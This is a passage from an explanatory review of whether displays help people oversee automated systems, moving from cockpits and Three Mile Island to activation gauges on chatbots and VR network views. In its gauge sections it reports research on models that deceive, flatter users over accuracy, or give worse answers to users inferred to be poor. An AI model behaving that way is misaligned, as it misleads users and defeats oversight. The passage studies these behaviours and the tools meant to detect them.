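| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | 1.03 | 0.43 |

Aircraft with the new glass-cockpit screens had fewer than half as many accidents per aircraft as those without them, but more than twice as many fatal accidents per flight hour. It would be unfair to judge the screens by either figure alone. Glass-cockpit aircraft flew fewer hours a year, which makes them look safer when accidents are counted per aircraft.

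The two groups also flew differently. Flying schools were more likely to use the conventional aircraft, and students tend to have slow, survivable accidents near a runway. Owners of glass-cockpit aircraft took longer trips and flew on instruments more, often in bad weather, where accidents are more likely to kill. But the glass-cockpit pilots were also more experienced and better qualified, which should have helped them. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the aviation regulator, concluded that the study found no significant overall improvement in safety. It did not conclude that the screens caused crashes, and the fatal accident rates are based on few accidents.

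A later study by a pilots' association covered about 20,000 aircraft. According to Flying's *Glass Cockpits Provide No Safety Benefit, Study Says*, it also found that the newer technology had not reduced accident rates. It found more accidents during take-off and landing in newer glass-cockpit aircraft, whereas the NTSB had found more in the conventional group. Such details depend heavily on which aircraft are compared.

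An accident over New Mexico in April 2007 suggests how a better display can still leave a pilot worse informed. Something blocked a light aircraft's pitot tube, the small pipe that measures airspeed. The pilot's glass display lost airspeed, altitude and rate of climb together, whereas a conventional cockpit would have lost only the airspeed dial. The screen showed that the air data computer had failed, but not why, or whether he could fix it in the air. AeroSafety World reports that the NTSB thought it was no longer realistic to expect average private pilots to understand the inner workings of their instruments, and that it recommended more training on particular displays and more information about how they fail. At the time, the written test for pilots didn't cover glass displays.

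### The light at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a pressure relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as it was meant to, then stuck open. A light in the control room had gone out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only whether the control system had sent the signal to close, not the valve's actual position.

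The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost over a third of its cooling water through the valve and another outlet. Readings from other instruments led the operators to believe, wrongly, that there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing what was lost, and part of the reactor core melted.

The plant had added that light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. When the valve stuck again, the light was easy to read, but it encouraged trained operators to believe the valve had closed. The President's Commission also blamed equipment failures and poor training. A high temperature in the pipe below the valve might have revealed the problem, but the operators attributed it to a known leak.

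An AI agent's trace can fail in the same way. "Return flight kept" may mean only that the agent sent a request to keep the flight, which may be what happened to the Delta passenger. A display can avoid this problem by checking the actual result. A sensor on the valve could have shown its position, and a booking agent could fetch the airline's record after each change and display it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

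In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people often find it hard to supervise machines, even with good instruments. Designers often automate work because they think people are unreliable. The first irony is that designers make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of trouble once the system is running. The second is that the operator they hoped to replace still has to do whatever they couldn't automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

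One difficulty is that operators learn to control a process by controlling it, so they get little practice if a machine does it nearly all the time. When they do have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual but are likely to have less. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, whose operators rarely step in, may need the most spending on training.

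Bainbridge also cited research that even a motivated person can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Factories sometimes made operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. If a machine is used because it decides faster or better than people can, an operator can't check each decision as it happens and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

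Bainbridge saw some use for displays. She wanted automatic systems to fail in obvious ways, since a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too large to manage. She also suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A display can't replace that practice. A traveller who lets an agent book every trip for three years will probably be slower to notice an odd fare rule, however clear the screen is.

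### A valve and a model

These cases give reason to doubt that an interface people like, or can use without help, will also improve their understanding or safety. They can't be used to estimate how often people will miss an AI system's errors. The control room and the cockpit probably make oversight look easier than it will be for the public, because the people in them had professional training or a licence.

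The comparison is closest when an AI agent acts on something with a recorded state, such as a ticket, a payment or a file, because somebody can look up the right answer. The valve at Three Mile Island also had a definite state, since it was either open or closed whatever the light showed.

For many properties of an AI model, nobody knows the correct reading, so a steady, well-labelled dial could be wrong for years before anyone had a way to find out. Suppose a dial beside the chat shows how honest the model is being. To test it, researchers would need answers that they already knew to be honest or dishonest. They could instruct a model to lie and see whether the dial moved, but a model that lies on instruction may be in a different internal state from one that misleads a user for some other reason. They would also have to decide whether a true answer that leaves out something important is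 dishonest.

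## Experiments that show users a model's internal state

Nobody knows the correct reading for an honesty dial, but three studies published between 2024 and 2026 tested similar gauges with users. The gauges appeared beside a chatbot conversation, much as Viégas and Wattenberg had proposed. Participants generally liked them, but it is less clear whether the gauges helped anyone catch a fault, which depends partly on what a gauge measures.

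### How researchers build a gauge

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer of its network. In the model behind the 2024 study, each list has 5,120 numbers, none of which represents "flattery" or "teenager" on its own. Many traits do seem to have a direction in which the activations tend to shift as the trait gets stronger, and a gauge measures how far they have shifted that way.

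The first step is to collect activations from contrasting examples. To build an empathy gauge, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, gave a small language model the same questions with instructions to respond with compassion and with instructions to be detached and dismiss the user's feelings. One question was how it would support a close friend who had just lost their job. Five pairs of instructions and 40 questions produced 400 replies for each trait. Another AI model rated the replies so that the researchers could discard any that didn't show the intended behaviour.

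They then averaged the activations from the compassionate replies, averaged those from the cold replies, and subtracted the second average from the first. This gives a direction, v, that points from cold to compassionate. The score s of a new activation a is

s = (a·v) / ‖v‖²

a·v is the sum you get by multiplying each number in a by the matching number in v and adding up the results. ‖v‖ is the length of v, so ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of its numbers.

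Suppose a model had only two numbers in each activation, and a researcher wanted a gauge for flattery. Two honest replies give (1, 1) and (3, −1), which average (2, 0). Two flattering replies give (5, 2) and (7, 4), which average (6, 3). Subtracting gives v = (4, 3), and ‖v‖² is 16 + 9 = 25. The researcher can now score anything:

| Activation | a·v | Score s |
|---|---|---|
| Average honest reply (2, 0) | 8 | 0.32 |
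| Average flattering reply (6, 3) | 33 | 1.32 |
| New activation (3, 1) | 15 | 0.60 |
| New activation (0, 5) | 15 | 0.60 |

Dividing by ‖v‖² ensures that the average flattering reply scores exactly 1 more than the average honest one. The two new activations are far apart but get the same score because the formula measures only movement along v. If a model can flatter people in a way that shifts its activations in some other direction, this gauge will miss it.

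A score of zero also need not mean neutral. In the example, the midpoint between the honest and flattering averages is 0.82, so an activation that scores 0.60 is closer to honest, and a chart that labels every positive score "sycophantic" would mislabel it. Karny and colleagues' charts could have the same problem, because they choose the label by whether the score is above or below zero, and they rescale the positive and negative scores without moving the zero.

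The other common method is to train a probe. A computer starts with labelled examples and adjusts one weight for each number in the activation until the weighted sum separates the two groups as well as possible. It then converts the sum into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%. Training a probe usually takes more examples than subtracting averages. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the methods on one model. On unfamiliar material, trained probes detected deception and high-stakes situations best, while subtracting averages worked best for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

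Both methods learn the trait from examples, so a gauge may fail on material that looks different. Bajwa and Poesio measured how often a probe gave a higher score to a random deceptive example than to a random honest one. Guessing would get 50%. On new examples of the kind used in training, three of their five deception probes got 100%. On conversations in which the model played a character with a reason to lie, the best of the five got only 70.6%. They note that an earlier team reached 96% on those conversations with a much larger model, so the lower result may be partly due to a weakness of small models. Still, a probe's results on familiar examples are weak evidence of how it will do on a new user's conversation.

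### A panel for age, gender, education and income

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, the first working version of the 2023 proposal. The team, which included Viégas and Wattenberg, built it around LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot model that anyone could download. A panel beside the chat shows the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. The user can override an estimate and have the chatbot answer again.

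The team could not find real conversations labelled with this information, so they had AI models play the users in 13,900 invented ones. On invented conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. With real people, the panel's average accuracy on age, gender and education was 78% after six turns. Averaged over all turns, it was 58.6% accurate for women and 70.4% for men.

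To read the model's estimate of a user's age, TalkTuner adds "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message and measures the activations at the end. This can show that the model can infer the user's age, but not that the age affects its answer. For example, a model might infer that someone is 70 and still explain long division exactly as it would to anyone else.

Chen and colleagues therefore changed the activations to see whether the answers changed. They trained a second set of probes and pushed the activations along the directions the probes found, for instance towards "older adult" or towards "adolescent". They wrote 30 questions for each of the four attributes, collected answers to each question under two settings, and asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the settings. GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute, compared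 with about half expected from guessing.

When the researchers asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available. A traveller's income doesn't affect which flights exist, so this is worse than suggesting a cheaper option. A traveller who saw only the chat window would have no reason to suspect that a richer customer might get a different answer.

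Chen and colleagues then recruited 19 people to use the system for three tasks: choosing an outfit for a friend's birthday party, planning a trip and designing an exercise plan. They used a plain chatbot for one task, the panel without controls for another, and the full panel for the third. Sixteen were students or researchers, nine had doctorates, and most came from science or technology, so they aren't representative of the public that wider oversight would have to include.

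Nearly half of the participants identified biased answers. One man asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, set his status to low, and got an eight-day one, a kind of bias the researchers had not expected. Three participants got longer and more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. A fourth participant, a woman, also got better answers that way, and was sad that the settings that produced them did not match who she was.

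A reading could be wrong about the person and still be useful. The same man noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the panel showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. The panel correctly showed what was influencing the suggestions, which he needed to know to fix them.

This is better evidence than a satisfaction score, because participants found specific faults and could change them immediately. But most of what they found came from moving a control and comparing the answers. They might have found some of the same biases in an ordinary chat window by typing "I'm a man" and asking again. The study didn't measure how many biases people missed, or how many they would have found by typing such statements. Forcing an activation may also produce a stronger reaction than a real low-income user would get, so the eight-day trip is better evidence of what the model can do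 than of what it usually does.

The panel had mixed effects on trust. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately the panel described them, although this accuracy is a poor guide to the rest of the chatbot's work. Others trusted the chatbot less after finding stereotypes, which seems more sensible. Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy, but participants still rated their wish to see the panel at 6.11 out of 7.

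Researchers have since built controls for other qualities. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a test in which 16 people revised text using either written instructions or sliders derived automatically from the model's activations. The test measured effort, sense of control and preference, which don't show whether the sliders help people notice mistakes.

### A personality chart for people designing a chatbot

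The 2025 study by Karny and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) looked at the model's representation of itself rather than of the user. The researchers asked 80 people to design a chatbot to give emotional support. Each participant wrote a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation starts) and predicted how strongly the chatbot would show eight traits, such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. About half then saw a circular chart of the gauge readings for their prompt, while the rest saw only a list of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could change the prompt at any time.

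People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But they wrote about as many different prompts as the other group (an average of 1.64 against 1.58), and the two groups ended up with chatbots that had similar personalities. The chart also made no clear difference to how well people thought they could predict unintended behaviour. There is no sign that it led people to act, which is one of the five steps from display to safety.

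After the conversation, the chart group rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, against 5.13 for the others. Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart significantly increased trust, but their figures make this doubtful. The chart group had given somewhat higher ratings before seeing any chart, although that gap was small enough to be chance, and the change in trust did not clearly differ between the two groups. If the chart did raise trust, that would be slightly worrying, because nothing in the study suggests that the chatbots had become more trustworthy.

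Karny and colleagues also report that people misjudged 11 of the 15 traits they could analyse. Participants expected more honesty and empathy than the gauges showed, and less sycophancy. Part of this mismatch may come from how the scales were set, which would weaken the case for giving people gauges. The researchers set the top of each scale by having another AI model write prompts that pushed the trait as far as possible. Participants had no way of knowing what a 10 looked like, so someone who gave her chatbot 8 out of 10 for empathy might have expected the right behaviour but chosen the wrong number.

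People did know roughly which prompts would produce more of a trait. Their predictions rose and fell with the readings for all 15 traits, and the correlation for empathy was 0.68, where 1 is the maximum. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their coarse rating scale may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were, and that people may be better calibrated than the study suggests.

One participant seems to have gotten a useful warning from the chart. They had asked the chatbot for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that it wasn't prioritizing those qualities, and then received false information from it. This is a single anecdote, and the gauge that might have been most useful in such a case was the chart's least reliable.

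### The trouble with a hallucination gauge

To check each gauge, Karny and colleagues had an AI model write 25 prompts that asked for the trait at five different levels, then tested how closely the gauge's readings followed the requested levels. They measured this with R², which is 1 if the readings follow the levels perfectly in a straight line and 0 if they don't follow them at all. Toxicity, empathy and three other traits scored between 0.73 and 0.90, and sycophancy scored about 0.56. The lowest score, 0.34, was for hallucination, which is when a model presents a false statement as fact, such as the invented court cases in the New York lawyer's brief.

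The researchers suspect that hallucination is hard to produce on demand. A more basic problem is that the chart was based on the system prompt, before anyone had asked a question. The same chatbot may correctly name the capital of France but get the tax rules for a French pension wrong, so a reading taken beforehand could at best indicate a general tendency to make things up.

A display that takes a new reading of the model's internal state for each answer has a better chance of helping users judge which answers to trust. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), a review of practical uses for interpretability research, lists methods that flag invented words while the model is still writing. It also cites the idea that a doctor could override a recommendation when the system's uncertainty is high. Showing that uncertainty would give users the information they need for calibrated trust,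 provided the readings differed between right and wrong answers.

A model's internal state may often not differ much between correct and incorrect answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. Detectors were much better at catching inventions that had little connection to what the model knew about a subject than errors built from real associations. For example, a model might say a politician was born in the city where he made his career. Because the model is drawing on something it knows, its activations could look much like those behind a correct answer, and readers would also find the error easy to believe.

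A model's internal activations may also add little to what software can learn from its output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a detector from output-side information and then added the activations. They used the same kind of measure as Bajwa and Poesio, the chance that the detector rates a wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a right one. Adding the activations raised it by about 0.4 percentage points for open-ended answers and 3.9 points for multiple-choice questions. A warning light could still be useful to users, but these results suggest that it would hardly need the activations.

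### A chart that changes during the conversation

In their next study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and dropped the hallucination gauge. They kept the gauges for empathy, toxicity and sycophancy and added others for how romantic, robotic and sophisticated the chatbot was. The readings updated after every message from the user. A panel below the circular chart showed the history of one trait, and a notice in the chat identified the largest change, for example "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic".

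The 246 participants each had two ten-minute conversations, one with an ordinary assistant and one with a chatbot told to be bold and willing to play any character. Nobody saw a chart in the first conversation. In the second, 81 people had no chart, 85 had a static chart of the system prompt, and 80 had the live version. Participants rated the chatbot on all six traits before and after each conversation.

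The researchers measured each person's error as the typical distance between the ratings and the gauge readings:

error = √[ (1/6) × Σ (rating − reading)² ]

The sum is over the six traits, and both the ratings and the readings range from −1 to 1. A person who was off by 0.6 on every trait had an error of 0.6. The main test compared people's final ratings with the average reading over the whole conversation.

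Without a chart, people's errors were about 0.6 to 0.7, and chatting didn't reduce them. In the first conversation, the error rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.63 afterwards for the assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing chatbot.

In the second conversation, people with either chart had smaller errors on average than people without one (effect size d = −0.36). If errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a chart would have a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time. People with the live chart also had smaller errors than people with the static one, by a similar amount (d = −0.32, or about 59% of the time). The benefit came mostly from the role-playing chatbot, whose readings varied more.

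The live chart was not clearly better than the static one when the researchers compared people's ratings with the first or last reading. They had expected this because they had asked people to judge the whole conversation. Still, the result for the live chart depends on one of several possible comparisons, and the researchers say future replications should preregister their hypotheses.

The charts may also have restrained people's confidence. People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, and trusted it slightly more. People with charts showed no such increase. This is an encouraging contrast with the higher trust in the earlier study, because the no-chart group gained confidence without gaining accuracy. But the rise in confidence was only just statistically significant, and a significant rise in one group doesn't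 prove that the groups differed.

### Marking people against the chart

This study used the readings shown on the chart as the correct answers, so a participant could improve just by moving her rating towards the reading she had seen.

Suppose that a person's own opinion of the chatbot is o, the average reading is g, and she gives the chart a weight w between 0 and 1. Her rating is then

rating = (1 − w) × o + w × g

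and its distance from the reading is (1 − w) × (o − g). The more weight she gives the chart, the smaller her measured error, whatever the gauge measures. Say she thinks the chatbot's empathy deserves 0.8, the gauge reads −0.4, and she gives the gauge a quarter of the weight. She will answer 0.5, and her measured error will fall from 1.2 to 0.9. If 0.8 was right all along, the chart has made her judgement worse and the study has recorded an improvement.

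The same thing would happen if the chart showed random numbers. People who looked at it would still come closer to those numbers than people who had never seen them.

Karny and colleagues reply that participants couldn't just copy the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation and not a single reading. That is partly right, since participants with the live chart had to follow several changing values and form an overall impression. But the history panel was there to help them do this, and averaging a set of readings is still reading a chart.

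The static chart is a better defence, because the people who had it never saw the later readings that the researchers used to score them. However, the comparison with the no-chart group combines both kinds of chart, and the starting values probably revealed part of the answer. The charts reduced measured error most (d = −0.49) on the prediction people made before chatting, with the chart beside the rating form. The researchers describe that task as mainly a check that people understood the chart.

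Two participants in the live group show why the choice of answer key matters. One watched the chart swing while asking about politics and retirement savings. This person had expected an empathetic chatbot, at 0.4, but rated it −0.4 at the end. That counts as a success by the study's measure because it is close to the average reading of −0.46.

The other participant asked for advice on making friends and on getting into audiobook narration. After looking at the chart, this participant decided to judge the chatbot by its words, called it "very kind and empathetic", and rated it 1, the highest possible score. The reading was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so the researchers count this as a serious error, though they agree that the replies seem supportive on the surface.

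The participant was not necessarily wrong. If the question was whether the chatbot's advice was kind, reading the advice is a reasonable way to find out. The gauge took its reading at the end of the user's message, so it did not measure the reply itself. The zero point may also have been off, in which case a moderately empathetic state could have produced a negative number. The researchers believe the model really was in a cold state while writing warm sentences, but the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

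A static chart led to the opposite kind of disagreement. One participant saw a slightly positive empathy reading but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The later readings, which a live gauge would have shown but the static chart did not, had fallen to an average of −0.51. The participant had noticed the lack of empathy by reading the chatbot's text.

The study shows that people recruited online can follow a live chart of six traits and use it in their judgements. That is progress, because a chart is only useful if people can read it. To find out whether it helps them understand the chatbot, researchers would need to check their judgements against something other than the chart's own readings. They could ask independent readers to rate the transcripts, or have participants predict how the chatbot would answer a new question. For safety, the most useful test would be to plant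 some flattering but wrong answers and see whether the chart helps people tell them from good ones.

### Whether the sycophancy gauge detects flattery

The best argument for looking at activations is that the text may not show what matters. Karny and colleagues give the example of a model that puts pleasing the user ahead of accuracy without any sign of this in its reply. A gauge that could catch this would be very valuable, but it would have to be right in the cases where reading the reply doesn't help.

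For their main check, they had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write 100 system prompts per trait that openly requested a level of that trait from 1 to 10, then compared the requested level with the gauge reading. R² was at least 0.90 for all six traits, much better than in the earlier study. Three people also rated 60 of the prompts, and their ratings differed from the requested level by about one point on average.

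This is good evidence that the gauge responds to instructions to flatter. As with the honesty dial, it is much weaker evidence about a model that flatters without being told to. The researchers also used such instructions to build the gauge. Half the questions in the check came from the set used to build it, and the researchers took readings from whichever layer of the network gave the best results in the check.

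They ran a second test that is closer to ordinary use. Another model wrote messages that should bring out each trait during a conversation, and the researchers measured how far the gauge moved:

| Trait the messages should bring out | Change with the assistant | Change with the role-playing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Robotic | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Sophisticated | 0.39 | 0.34 |
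| Romantic | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Toxic | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Sycophantic | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Karny and colleagues take this as confirmation that the readings move in the right direction. They do, but the sycophancy reading barely changes with the ordinary assistant, which is the setting most people would use. The gauge may barely detect flattery that arises in conversation, or the messages may not have made the chatbot flatter anyone, in which case the steady reading would be correct. Either way, the test gives users little reason to rely on a low sycophancy reading.

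The probe in Bajwa and Poesio's work on the same model may also confuse flattery with deserved agreement. In one of their sycophancy examples, a professor believes that Bishkek is in Germany. A sycophantic reply agrees, while a candid one places the city in Kyrgyzstan. The training set also included honest replies that agreed with a professor who was right, to keep the probe from classifying all agreement as flattery. The best probe ranked sycophantic replies above candid ones 87.9% of the time on arithmetic questions with the same format. But Bajwa and Poesio did not separately test whether it could distinguish flattery from deserved agreement, and they warn that it may partly detect repetition of the user's words. If so, a gauge based on it would also rise when a chatbot repeated a user's correct statement.

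Even with a good gauge, users would have to trust whoever supplies it. Karny and colleagues point out that a chatbot company could quietly lower the sycophancy reading to make its product seem safer. Users couldn't check this, because they see only the finished chart.

### Whether novices can follow researchers' tools

A gauge reduces thousands of numbers to one. Some researchers have tried to show non-experts more detail with simplified versions of the tools that specialists use to study how a model arrives at an answer.

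*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a website with three such tools. One shows which words in a question most influenced the answer, another shows what kind of task the model seems to be doing, and the third maps how information flows through the model's layers. A second AI model writes a plain-language explanation of each picture. Eidt and Feldhus tested the site with 18 undergraduates, asking them three multiple-choice questions about each tool. Students who were new to language models answered 95% of the questions correctly, and those with the most experience answered all of them correctly.

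Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the site reduced the barriers to understanding. But all 18 students were studying computer science, and almost all of them got almost every question right, so the questions may have been easy. Experience made no statistically significant difference, but a test with such high scores is unlikely to reveal one. No comparison group answered the questions without the site or without the written explanations, and the students often relied on help from the person running the session. They also found some of the pictures confusing, especially the coloured grids showing word influence.

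*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, provides a tougher test through a website that lets people experiment on a model. The website translates the activations at each layer into the words they most resemble, so users can watch a prediction develop. Users can also drag an activation from one sentence into another. The model normally completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but it answers "Paris" if a user drags in the right activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. This shows that the model used the information at that spot, which a gauge reading alone can't show.

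Before building the site, Lincroft and colleagues watched 13 philosophy students use a version that required some programming. One student was looking for gender stereotypes and gave the model a list of pairs, such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", that ended with "pilot:". In several middle layers, "steward" ranked highly before the model settled on another word. Like most of the students, this one had found something interesting but couldn't tell whether it would hold for other sentences or how to draw a firm conclusion about the model from it.

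For the main study, the team recruited 61 people with no formal background in AI. About half used PatchLens, and the others used Transformer Explainer, an established teaching site that shows how a small language model is put together. Everyone then took a 13-question test. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the other group 8.66. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make a large advantage for PatchLens very unlikely. Nobody took the test before using a site, and no group took it without using one, so the study can't show how much either group learned.

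PatchLens did make people more willing to experiment. Twenty-one of its 32 users wrote at least one sentence of their own from scratch, compared with one of the 29 who used the other site. PatchLens users also found the work less mentally demanding. Supporters of wider oversight hope for this kind of curiosity, which could lead people to faults that tutorial writers didn't anticipate.

PatchLens users rated their ability to explain the material at 3.45 out of 5, about the same as the other group's 3.30, but they answered 57% of the questions correctly, compared with the other group's 67%. They scored lowest, and overrated themselves most, on topics that included the difference between a model being confident and a model being correct.

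## Evidence on three-dimensional and game-like displays

The gauges and teaching sites in these experiments were all two-dimensional. Some designers expect virtual reality (VR) headsets or 3D games to make neural networks easier to understand by giving people more room to look around. One obstacle is that a model's activations have thousands of dimensions, while a 3D space has only three.

### Squeezing thousands of dimensions into three

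Three towns can all be 100 km from each other if they lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but no fourth place on a flat map is 100 km from all three. The least distorted flat drawing of four equidistant points is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. In three dimensions, the fourth point can sit above the triangle, at the tip of a pyramid, making all six distances equal, but no fifth point can be that same distance from the other four.

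Each extra dimension allows one more equidistant point. In the model behind TalkTuner, an activation has 5,120 numbers, so 5,121 activations could all be equally far apart. The table shows how much the best possible picture would distort smaller sets of equidistant points. Each figure is the ratio of the longest distance in the picture to the shortest, which would be 1 if there were no distortion.

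| Equidistant points | Flat picture | 3D picture |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | at least 30 | at least 9 |

To see where the 9 comes from, suppose that the closest points in the 3D picture are 1 cm apart and that each point is the centre of a ball 1 cm wide. The balls don't overlap, and together they have the volume of one ball 10 cm wide, so the cluster of balls must be at least 10 cm across. The two farthest points are then at least 9 cm apart, although the original points were all the same distance from each other.

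Random directions in 5,120 dimensions come close to this case, since almost all pairs are the same distance apart to within about 3%. Real activations have more of a pattern, and a good projection can keep some of it, but somebody has to choose which part. The flattery gauge in the earlier example gave two very different activations the same score because it measured only one direction. A three-dimensional picture shows only three of the thousands of directions, so it can also put very different activations side by side. A player in a world like ank's would naturally assume that neighbouring objects were alike.

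### Depth in pictures of data

By these figures, a 3D picture distorts less than a flat one, but viewers lose some of that advantage because near objects hide the ones behind them and perspective makes equal lengths look unequal. In 2013, the visualization researchers Michael Sedlmair, Tamara Munzner and Melanie Tory had two people score how clearly known groups of points stood apart in 816 scatterplots, made from 75 datasets with many dimensions. Flat plots were often good enough, while 3D plots that the viewer could rotate rarely helped and often made things worse. When a flat plot failed, the most promising remedy was to flatten the data in a different way.

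The study used only two judges, and separating coloured dots is much simpler than finding a fault in a model. The task is still relevant because anyone looking at a 3D cloud of activations has to start by seeing which points belong together. Depth is more useful when the display shows something with a physical shape, such as a building or a tumour.

### Learning in a headset

Much more research has tested whether VR helps students. Makransky, Terkildsen and Mayer (2019), in *Adding immersive virtual reality to a science lab simulation causes more presence*, had 52 university students learn from a laboratory simulation on a desktop screen or in a headset. Students felt much more present in the headset (d = 1.30) but learned less (d = 0.80). If scores follow a bell curve, a student at the desktop would outscore one in a headset about 71% of the time. Brain activity measurements also indicated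 a higher mental load in the headset (d = 0.59), and the researchers think the headset may have overloaded and distracted the students.

Some later experiments have favoured headsets. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Virtual Reality Immersion on Learning Outcomes*, showed 64 students two five-minute videos, one about the thyroid gland and one about how to resuscitate a patient. Half watched flat videos on a monitor, and the others watched 360° versions in a headset. The headset group learned considerably more from both videos and found the thyroid lesson less demanding. Neither group could interact with the videos, so interactivity can't explain the difference.

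Whether VR helps may also depend on the kind of learning. In *Seeing through the virtual reality*, Shan and colleagues (2026) compared VR with multimedia video among 92 students. Video was better for remembering the material, while VR was better for applying it to new problems and for building a mental model, an internal picture of how something works, particularly when the task was difficult. This finding is probably the best reason in this research to try immersive displays for oversight, because people supervising an AI system have to recognise mistakes they haven't seen before.

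Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, mostly find that immersive displays modestly improve learning. *The Potential of Immersive Virtual Reality to Enhance Learning*, a summary from the Technical University of Munich, describes a meta-analysis of 48 experiments from 2016 to 2020. Immersive VR improved learning by 0.38 standard deviations overall and by 0.61 in schools. *Effectiveness of Immersive Technologies in Science Education* (Özaşkın Arslan and Uluçınar Sağır, 2026) combined 218 studies of virtual, augmented and mixed reality. It also found gains, but the results varied widely, and the newest study dates from June 2021. *Turning Play into Progress*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 22 studies, found that VR with game elements improved learning and motivation but did not significantly reduce mental load or raise confidence.

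A VR lesson can beat a lecture simply because students get to do something, which they can also do on a desktop computer. *Meta-Analysis of STEM Learning Using Virtual Reality* found an overall benefit of 0.33 and listed desktop displays among the conditions with the largest effects. In *Effects of virtual reality-based simulation education for nursing students*, simulations without a headset raised knowledge by 0.43, while immersive ones had no clear effect. That gap could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that headsets are worse. The subject of the lesson made a clearer difference. Lessons built around situations raised knowledge by 0.66, while lessons in particular skills did not clearly raise it.

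These findings are hard to apply to AI. The designer of a thyroid lesson can copy a real thyroid, but nobody knows what a language model should look like. Anyone designing a display of one has to invent a layout, and people could learn that layout perfectly and still misunderstand the model.

### Walking through an image classifier

Image classifiers, networks that identify what a picture shows, are easier to display as a space the user can walk through because many of their activations themselves form pictures. Linse, Alshazly and Martinetz (2022), in *A walk in the black-box*, built a VR program that lays the network out across the floor like a conveyor system in a workshop. The user picks up a photograph with a handheld tool and puts it into the first layer. Panels further along show how each layer responds to different parts of the photograph. The panels are flat, and the program uses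 the third dimension only to arrange them, which avoids most of the projection problem.

Linse and colleagues studied how networks memorize images instead of learning what is in them, using the program. They used a normally trained network to generate pictures that it would classify as a panda, and the pictures had large black spots like those on a panda's face. Networks that had memorized their training images produced fine, noisy patterns with no recognisable objects. Memorization is a real fault, and a person can see it in these pictures, but Linse and colleagues are experts who had deliberately trained the networks to memorize. Readers can also see the difference without a headset, in the flat images in the article. The researchers think the 3D environment promotes deeper understanding because it has room for more information, but their case study didn't test this on other people.

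In *Using Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks in Virtual Reality for Machine Learning* (2019), Meissler, Wohlan and colleagues asked 14 people who worked in computing to try a similar program. Most knew little about convolutional neural networks. They read an introduction, explored a small network in VR, and rated their own knowledge as higher afterwards. They also found it fun, and half said that it shut out distractions. But they took no test, and nobody tried a desktop version for comparison. Meissler and colleagues conclude that VR definitely doesn't distract people from learning. Self-ratings can't establish this, and students in the 2019 laboratory study learned less even though they also felt more present.

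Inkarbekov, Monahan and Pearlmutter (2023), in *Visualization of AI Systems in Virtual Reality*, found only 18 suitable studies among 940 search results. They list mental overload, limited screen resolution and motion sickness among the difficulties, and found no standard way of showing a network. Their search ended in January 2023, just after ChatGPT's launch, so the review offers little evidence about current systems. *Deep Learning Development Environment in Virtual Reality* (2019) described existing 3D displays as overloading non-experts with information and proposed VR as the remedy. Its reasoning was that people inside a virtual space can inspect whatever they like, but that freedom could just as easily add to the overload.

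### Interactive diagrams and games

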